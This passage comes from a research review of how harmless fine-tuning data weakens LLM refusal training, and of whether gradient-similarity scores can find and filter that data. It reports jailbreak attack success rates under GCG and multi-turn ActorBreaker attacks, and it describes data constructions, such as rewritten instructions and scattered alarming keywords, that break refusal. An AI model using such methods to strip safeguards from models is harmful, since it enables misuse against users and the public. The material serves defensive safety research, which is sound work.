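When Springer and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B, random examples did little harm, and high-scoring examples raised harmfulness by 1.94 points more than random ones did. On Qwen3-1.7B, random examples did much more harm than on Llama, and the additional increase from high-scoring examples was 0.76 points. A ceiling on harmfulness would produce this pattern, but the score may also transfer less well to Qwen.

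The score can also fail to help when the baseline is low. With LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B, the high-scoring Alpaca examples did no more harm than random ones. The training was strong enough to break refusal, since Pure-Bad raised harmfulness to 4.89, but neither set of Alpaca examples broke it. Springer and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

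The effect of selection on Llama 2 also persists after some mixing with ordinary data. When Guan and colleagues made their highest-scoring outliers 1% of a 2,000-example Dolly set, the model became significantly more harmful than after training on random examples alone. Replacing those 20 examples would have made no difference if all harmless data did equal damage.

### What a gradient at the start cannot show

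Springer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a first-order score may miss dangerous data. The gradient changes as training moves the parameters, so updates that start out perpendicular to the directions refusal depends on can later turn towards them.

This analysis starts from the same kind of Fisher matrix and defines the alignment-sensitive subspace as the few directions with large eigenvalues. Unrelated fine-tuning can harm refusal even though this subspace is small, because fine-tuning directions aren't random and don't stay fixed. If a model has n parameters and the subspace has d dimensions, a random direction has only about d/n of its squared length inside the subspace. With 1,000 sensitive directions and three billion parameters, that is one part in three million, so fine-tuning in a fixed, random direction would almost never harm refusal.

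Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original parameters θ*, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. After training for a short time t in very small steps,

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) Hg + terms of order t³.

The dot products in a gradient score use only g. The second term can point into the sensitive subspace even when g doesn't.

Training can change refusal even when the score is zero at the start. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, refusal depends only on b, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. At a = b = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only a, and a score that compares this gradient with anchors along b is exactly zero. But the gradient with respect to b is −a, so once a has grown, training also increases b. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2.

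If the Fisher eigenvalue for b is 100, the damage to refusal is ½ × 100 × b². Doubling the training time from t = 0.1 to t = 0.2 raises b from 0.005 to 0.02 and the damage from 0.00125 to 0.02, a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If the original gradient had pointed partly along b, b would have grown in proportion to t, and doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by four.

Springer and colleagues state this as a general result. They assume that refusal depends on a few sharp directions, that the fine-tuning gradient starts nearly perpendicular to them, and that curvature bends the training path towards them. They argue that under these conditions the loss of alignment grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training. Their proof subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the lower bound can fall below zero and the rate remains unproven. The mechanism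 doesn't depend on that step, as the two-parameter case shows.

How much real safety loss arises this way is unknown, since Springer and colleagues found that the curvature term required too much computation to measure. They instead measured how far each fine-tuned model's total weight change lay along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, this overlap score separated most of the harmful training sets from the benign ones. It failed to flag the Alpaca examples with high gradient-similarity scores, even though these raised Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that it may have missed them because of the variety of Alpaca's tasks or noise from compressing the weights. The overlap score also failed to track harmfulness under LoRA.

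The timing of the damage suggests that curvature isn't the main cause when the data scores high. Drift caused by curvature should start slowly, but He and colleagues found that most of the harm from their top subset came in the first five updates. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues also found that movement towards a danger direction was fastest at the start, although that direction needn't match the sensitive subspace in the theory. Curvature remains a plausible explanation for damage from low-scoring data, a case that Guo and colleagues' results leave open.

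The limit applies to scores computed once, at the original parameters. In the two-parameter case, the gradient at t = 0.1 is about (−1.005, −0.1), so a score computed there would reflect the push on b. Adding later checkpoints, as TracIn does, could recover some of the missing information, but the developer would first have to train the model on the data for a while.

### Answering what the model would have refused

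*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang et al.) attributes the safety loss to the change in behavior that an example trains. If an aligned model would refuse a harmless request, training it to answer teaches it to replace a refusal with an answer, and it may then start answering harmful requests too.

One experiment took 100 ordinary Alpaca examples and rewrote only the instructions, using a search that made a refusal more likely. One rewrite refers to a computer virus and a worm as "these two malicious computer programs". Each instruction had four versions, from least to most likely to trigger a refusal, and all four kept the original harmless answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four sets. After LoRA training on each set, its harmfulness scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 after training with the original instructions.

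This is good evidence that not all harmless data would have the same effect, because the answers, number of examples and number of updates were the same each time. The team used one training seed, but the scores rose at every step. In related experiments with LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 3% after fine-tuning on 1,000 unmodified GSM8K examples and 2% after fine-tuning on 1,000 SAMSum dialogue summaries.

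The bidirectional score might well detect the rewritten examples, though nobody has scored them. When a model is likely to refuse, training on a helpful answer produces a large gradient, and the update must make the refusal less probable.

A second experiment suggests a harder problem for any score computed before training. Wang and colleagues made two training sets by adding four alarming keywords to each harmless instruction, together at the end in the first set and scattered through the text in the second. Before training, Llama 3.1 refused 94% of the first set and 91% of the second. Its ASR was 5% after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. Their explanation is that the model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place, whereas scattered words force it to refuse less in general. The two sets contained the same keywords and answers and triggered refusals almost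 equally often, so the initial refusal rate couldn't predict the outcome. Whether the initial gradients could is unknown, but a shortcut that the model learns during training may be hard to detect from them.

Overturned refusals can't be the main cause of safety loss in every dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused only 2% of the high-scoring Alpaca examples from He and colleagues, yet LoRA training on them raised its harmfulness score to 1.59. The format of these examples is a likelier cause. They also did much less damage in this LoRA training than when He and colleagues trained all of Llama 2's parameters on them.

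Wang and colleagues also compared whole weight updates after 25 steps. In the matrices they examined, the update from rewritten examples had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with an update from harmful training data, compared with 0.11 for the same examples with their original instructions. With a second harmful dataset, the similarities were 0.30 and 0.29. Similarity to harmful training therefore barely separated data that breaks refusal from data that doesn't. When they kept only the 5% of weights where the two updates from harmless data differed most, the similarities with the first harmful dataset were 0.13 and 0.04, but they could choose those weights only after training on both sets. They did not compare these updates with one from training on refusals, so their results don't show whether subtracting a safe reference helps here as it did on Llama 2.

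## Does removing high-scoring data keep a model safer?

Removing high-scoring data has made models safer in some experiments but not others. Reddy and colleagues discarded the highest-scoring fifth of Tulu 3, and all four models they then trained became harder to attack. In smaller experiments on code, medical and mathematics data, removal helped little on average, and one model became clearly less safe.

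### Why removal is a different test from selection

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model only on the highest-scoring examples. A developer would instead discard those examples and train on the rest. A ranking can be very good at selecting data that makes a model less safe and still be nearly useless for this kind of filtering.

Suppose an ordinary Alpaca example pushes the model one unit towards compliance, and each of the top 100 pushes it ten. A model trained only on the top 100 then gets ten times the usual push per example. But in the full dataset of about 50,000 examples, those 100 supply only 1,000 of roughly 50,900 units, so removing them reduces the total push by about 2%. For a larger reduction, the developer has to remove more examples, which are less extreme on average. If each example in the top fifth pushes the model three units and each of the rest pushes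 it half a unit, removing the top fifth halves the average push.

Even if removing high-scoring examples halves the effect of fine-tuning on refusal, the remaining data may still be enough to make the model comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, some of which contribute more than others. If they are right, removing the high-scoring ones can reduce the loss of safety but not prevent it.

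Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested removal on behaviors that a model acquires in instruction tuning. They trained an early version of the open model OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and scored each example's influence on seven behaviors, using gradients, activations and a judge model. Then they retrained the model without the top-scoring 10% or 25%. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing random examples. One behavior was telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, but removing the 10% judged most influential didn't make the model use it less.

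Refusal was the exception, becoming less common when Rosser and Lee removed the examples that their probes and judge model ranked highest. Training on coding problems alone didn't produce refusal at all. A model apparently learns to refuse from particular examples. The experiment doesn't show whether particular examples also make a model stop refusing, as a safety filter assumes.

### How SimpleLoRIF scores a large dataset

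Reddy and colleagues score examples with SimpleLoRIF, their simplified version of LoRIF (low-rank influence functions). LoRIF corrects each gradient comparison for the curvature of the loss. They dropped this correction because they needed only to rank the examples, not to estimate how much each one changes the loss.

As described earlier, SimpleLoRIF compresses each layer's activations and output gradients separately. For layer ℓ and example z, it computes the small grid

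M_ℓ(z) = (δY_ℓ P_out)ᵀ (X_ℓ P_in),

where the rows of X_ℓ are the activations for each token, the rows of δY_ℓ are the output gradients, and P_in and P_out are fixed random matrices. Random projection preserves dot products on average, so two compressed gradients should be about as similar as the originals.

The method approximates each grid by a product uvᵀ of two vectors, so the similarity of two examples is

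s(z, z′) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ · u′_ℓ)(v_ℓ · v′_ℓ).

The product (u · u′)(v · v′) equals the dot product of the two approximated grids. For example, u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3) give a grid with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3), while u′ = (1, 0) and v′ = (1, 1) give a grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the grids entry by entry and adding the results gives 2 + 6 = 8. The formula also gives 2 × 4 = 8, without building either grid.

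Using only the last four transformer blocks cut scoring time by about 92%, which helped a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, score all of Tulu 3 in about an hour.

Reddy and colleagues took the harmful anchors from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They grouped the anchors into clusters with similar gradients and scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster's average gradient. An example can therefore score high by resembling one kind of harmful response, even if it differs from the others. Unlike the bidirectional score, this score uses no safe anchors. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and named the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

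### What happened after removing the top fifth

Reddy and colleagues trained four models on SafeTulu and on four comparison datasets. The comparison datasets were the full Tulu 3 and three versions of it, each with a different 20% removed. The researchers chose what to remove at random, by the bidirectional score, or by how unsafe each text looked to a judge model, Qwen 3 8B.

The two tests were GCG and ActorBreaker. GCG is an automated attack that appends a string of characters to each harmful request and adjusts the string to the model under test. ActorBreaker starts a conversation with innocent questions and gradually approaches the harmful subject over several turns. Both used requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and a separate classifier judged the responses. The first table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent under GCG. The figures after ± are standard errors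 over three training runs, not standard deviations as in earlier tables.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 48.3 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 0.3 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.0 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
| Judge model's top 20% removed | 47.3 ± 1.2 | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 46.3 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 0.7 |
| Bidirectional top 20% removed | 46.3 ± 2.6 | 35.3 ± 2.0 | 49.0 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 0.7 |
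| SimpleLoRIF top 20% removed | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate for every model. The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and comes from Qwen, where the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, or about 11 percentage points.

Random removal is a fairer baseline than full training because it leaves a dataset of the same size. Compared with random removal, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 15.0 points on Qwen (standard error 2.6), 9.7 on the small Llama (0.7), 6.7 on Olmo (2.6) and 2.7 on the large Llama (0.9). On the large Llama, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 4.7 points compared with full training, but random removal alone lowered it by 2.0. The standard errors are rough because they come from only three runs, but reductions on all four models are unlikely to be due to chance.

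The gains in the multi-turn test were smaller.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 43.0 ± 4.4 | 42.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 1.2 | 41.7 ± 1.5 |
| Random 20% removed | 41.7 ± 2.7 | 43.3 ± 2.0 | 46.0 ± 0.6 | 43.7 ± 1.2 |
| Judge model's top 20% removed | 39.7 ± 0.9 | 41.7 ± 0.3 | 45.7 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 1.5 |
| Bidirectional top 20% removed | 42.0 ± 2.6 | 43.3 ± 1.5 | 46.7 ± 0.7 | 41.3 ± 0.9 |
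| SimpleLoRIF top 20% removed | 36.3 ± 1.2 | 39.7 ± 0.3 | 43.3 ± 1.2 | 37.7 ± 2.3 |

SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 3 to 6 points compared with random removal. Each difference is only about two standard errors, but the ASR was again lower in all four comparisons. The models trained on SafeTulu still gave an unsafe answer to about two in five requests.

Reddy and colleagues don't report the models' ASR before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much safety loss the filter prevented, or whether training on Tulu 3 caused any. Tulu 3 includes safety training, so it may have strengthened refusal in some of these models. The results show that the choice of data affects safety, but they don't show that the filter preserved safety the models already had. Reddy and colleagues also don't report results for harmful requests asked plainly, the usual test in the earlier experiments.

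### Why did the bidirectional score do worse?

Averaged over the four models, the attack success rate under GCG was 37.4% after random removal, 35.0% after removal by the bidirectional score and 28.9% after removal by SimpleLoRIF. In the multi-turn test, removal by the bidirectional score was no better than random removal, with average rates of 43.3% and 43.7% respectively.

This is surprising because safe anchors had greatly improved the ranking on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same score also worked well as a filter for Dolly in Wu, Qi and colleagues' experiments.

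The choice of anchors is one likely reason for the difference. Reddy and colleagues built both anchor averages from SafeRLHF, which covers many kinds of harm, and this variety may have weakened the harmful average. SafeRLHF's safe responses may also mix cautious answers with refusals, which would reduce the contrast between the two averages. SimpleLoRIF avoids the first problem by using clusters. The two filters differ in too many ways to show whether safe anchors helped or hurt. Adding safe anchors to SimpleLoRIF and changing nothing else would test this.

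### Did the safer models become less useful?

A filter could lower the ASR by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, or by making it too incompetent to answer. Reddy and colleagues checked for excess refusals with OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound risky. The models refused 62.5% of them on average after training on SafeTulu, 63.6% after training on all of Tulu 3 and 60.7% after random removal. The filter hardly changed the refusal rate, which was very high in all three cases.

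They also tested general knowledge, instruction following, coding, mathematics and medicine. On the two Llama models and Olmo, every SafeTulu score was within 2.3 points of the full-training score. On Qwen, all six scores were higher with SafeTulu, by up to 8.9 points, but most of that difference probably comes from at least one poor run with the full dataset. Random removal also raised the scores, and the full-training runs varied widely, with a standard error of 8.2 points on GSM8K.

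The bidirectional filter's one worrying result was a drop in GSM8K accuracy on the small Llama from 33.4% to 23.5%, although the standard error was 4.9 points.

### How much data should a developer remove?

Reddy and colleagues repeated the GCG test on Llama 3.2 1B with different shares of Tulu 3 removed.

| Share removed | ASR, judge model (%) | ASR, SimpleLoRIF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 ± 1.5 | 38.0 ± 1.5 |
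| 5% | 36.3 ± 1.9 | 35.0 ± 1.5 |
| 10% | 35.0 ± 1.5 | 33.7 ± 1.2 |
| 20% | 39.0 ± 1.6 | 30.3 ± 0.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 ± 2.5 | 39.0 ± 0.6 |

With SimpleLoRIF, the ASR fell steadily as up to 20% of the data was removed, then returned to about its starting value at 40%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the filter runs out of damaging examples and starts removing ones that support safety. The judge model reached that point at about 10%, so they infer that gradients identify more of the damaging data than the judge does.

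That explanation fits the figures, but they don't include a random removal of 40%. If removing 40% at random also raised the ASR, the ranking might still have been helping. The sweep also covers only one model and one test. The best cutoff could differ for another dataset, and finding it would take a training run for each share tested. A developer who removed 40% to be cautious would have discarded about 376,000 examples with no safety benefit.

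### The filter removed safety training

Two parts of Tulu 3, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, teach models to respond safely to harmful requests. SimpleLoRIF removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, about twice its overall removal rate. The removed examples included refusals. In one pair that Reddy and colleagues show, the filter removed a one-sentence refusal and kept a longer one that suggested a legal alternative.

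Refusals share a topic with unsafe responses, and a score computed without safe anchors can't correct for this. Taking the gradient over the whole response makes the problem worse because it gives little weight to the opening words, where refusals and unsafe responses differ most.

Other gradient methods have the same problem. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behavior to its training data, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 openly unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They scored each method on how well it ranked the unsafe examples above the rest, with 1 being perfect. When they added about 100 refusals to the harmless data, the average score for gradient cosine similarity on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.567 to 0.442. The score for LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372, while the score for WildGuard, a text classifier, fell only from 0.827 to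 0.817.

The models' ASR fell even though removing so many safety examples should have made them less safe. The remaining 60% may have been enough to teach refusal. Qi and colleagues found that doubling the number of safety examples added to Alpaca brought no further gain. The filter may also have removed the less useful refusals. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the kept ones, and a stock phrase may teach a model less than a refusal that addresses the request. Safety datasets also often include full answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, to discourage needless refusals. If the filter removed many of these, it removed examples that teach compliance as well as examples that teach refusal.

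The judge model's results suggest that discarding safety data does not help by itself. The judge model removed similar shares of the two parts, 32.8% and 44.3%, but did not lower the ASR by more than a few points on any model. SimpleLoRIF's advantage must come from which safety examples it removed or from what it removed elsewhere, such as the simple coding tasks and narrative arithmetic described earlier.

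The score therefore seems to measure a mixture of how close an example is to harmful subjects and how much it moves the model towards harmful behavior. The top fifth as a group did more damage than a random fifth, but a high score is weak evidence that any single example is damaging. Reddy and colleagues have released a tool that can build other versions of the filtered dataset by applying the filter only to chosen parts. Leaving both safety parts whole and filtering the rest would show whether removing refusals made the model less safe but other removals more than made up for it.

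### Code, medicine and mathematics

Tulu 3 mixes many kinds of data, but developers often fine-tune a model for one task. Li and colleagues tested removal on three single-task datasets: Magicoder for programming, PubMedQA for medical questions and MetaMath for mathematics. They drew 10,000 examples from each, removed 2,000 either at random or because a method ranked them as riskiest, and trained three models on the remaining 8,000. GPT-4o rated the responses to DirectHarm4, and the ASR is the share rated 5. Each cell gives the ASR in percent after removal at random, by the bidirectional gradient score and by LARF, in that order.

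| Training data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.0 / 25.3 / 22.0 | 14.5 / 10.8 / 10.3 | 37.5 / 33.3 / 31.5 |
| Medicine | 29.3 / 32.8 / 28.8 | 11.0 / 20.5 / 10.3 | 25.8 / 22.5 / 20.5 |
| Mathematics | 18.8 / 18.0 / 18.0 | 14.5 / 16.5 / 14.5 | 26.3 / 25.5 / 25.5 |

The ASR averaged 22.8% over the nine results after both random removal and removal by the gradient score. The gradient score did better in six cases and worse in three. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 with medical data, removal by the gradient score left the model nearly twice as likely to give a fully harmful answer as random removal did (an ASR of 20.5% compared with 11.0%). LARF was never worse than random removal, but its average ASR of 20.1% is only a modest improvement.

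With code data, filtering by gradient score lowered the ASR for all three models, by about 3.6 points on average, but with mathematics data it made almost no difference. Li and colleagues found that about 259 per 1,000 responses in Magicoder were written as point-by-point lists, compared with only 7 in MetaMath and 2 in PubMedQA. Lists are the best-supported example of a harmless format that weakens refusal, so the mathematics and medical data may have contained few unusually damaging examples. This would also help explain why filtering worked better on mixed datasets such as Dolly and Tulu 3.

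Li and colleagues also used a mild form of training, LoRA on only two of the weight matrices in each layer, which may have caused little safety loss for filtering to prevent. They give no results for training on all 10,000 examples, so the safety loss without filtering is unknown. They report one result for each filtered dataset, with no measure of spread, and some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

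Filtering did little harm to task performance, with scores staying within two points of those after random removal. LARF also lowered the ASR on three much larger models trained on PubMedQA, by less than one point for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B and by 6 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering data can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and they suggest combining it with safer training methods.

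### Removing openly unsafe examples

Removal ought to be easier when the harmful examples are few and openly unsafe. Jiao and colleagues tested this on their mixtures of about 10,000 examples, which contained no added refusals. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked as most unsafe, then retrained three models. The unsafe examples came from three sources, which gives nine results, and the table shows the average ASR.

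| Training data | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Harmless and unsafe examples | 49.6 |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 48.9 |
| 30 removed by hidden-state similarity | 47.1 |
| 30 removed by GradSafe | 46.7 |
| 30 removed by LESS | 40.7 |
| Harmless examples only | 40.1 |

Removing 30 examples with LESS, which compares gradients, lowered the ASR almost as much as removing all 66 to 97 unsafe examples. Removing examples with WildGuard barely helped, even though WildGuard was better at recognizing unsafe text. Comparing gradients may therefore have identified the unsafe examples that affected the models most.

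However, the test was small. The published percentages are consistent with 10 to 30 test requests per source, which matches the number of reference examples LESS used for scoring. If the test requests were those same examples, LESS had an advantage, because it had searched for the training data most similar to them. Jiao and colleagues also don't report the effect of removing 30 random examples, though this would probably have changed little.

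Pan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a mixture that did contain refusals. Their gradient method and Llama Guard 3 each flagged 100 examples from the mixture, 57 of them unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 1 of 20 test requests (5%) when retrained without the examples flagged by the gradient method, and to 10 of 20 (50%) when retrained without those flagged by Llama Guard 3. Because both methods flagged the same number of unsafe examples, the gap must come from which examples were removed or from variation between training runs.

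Rosser and Lee found that removing the data a gradient method scored highest made a model little safer than removing data at random. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half of the mixture. The model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time with nothing removed, 13.9% after random removal and 12.2% after removal by the gradient method, EKFAC. That last difference could be due to chance, since each rate is based on about 800 answers. An activation-based method lowered the rate to 6.1%, although it removed slightly fewer of the financial examples than EKFAC did. Using a judge model that read the text removed 97% of the financial examples and lowered the rate to zero. When a reader can recognize the harmful training data, a gradient score may add nothing to a good judge model.
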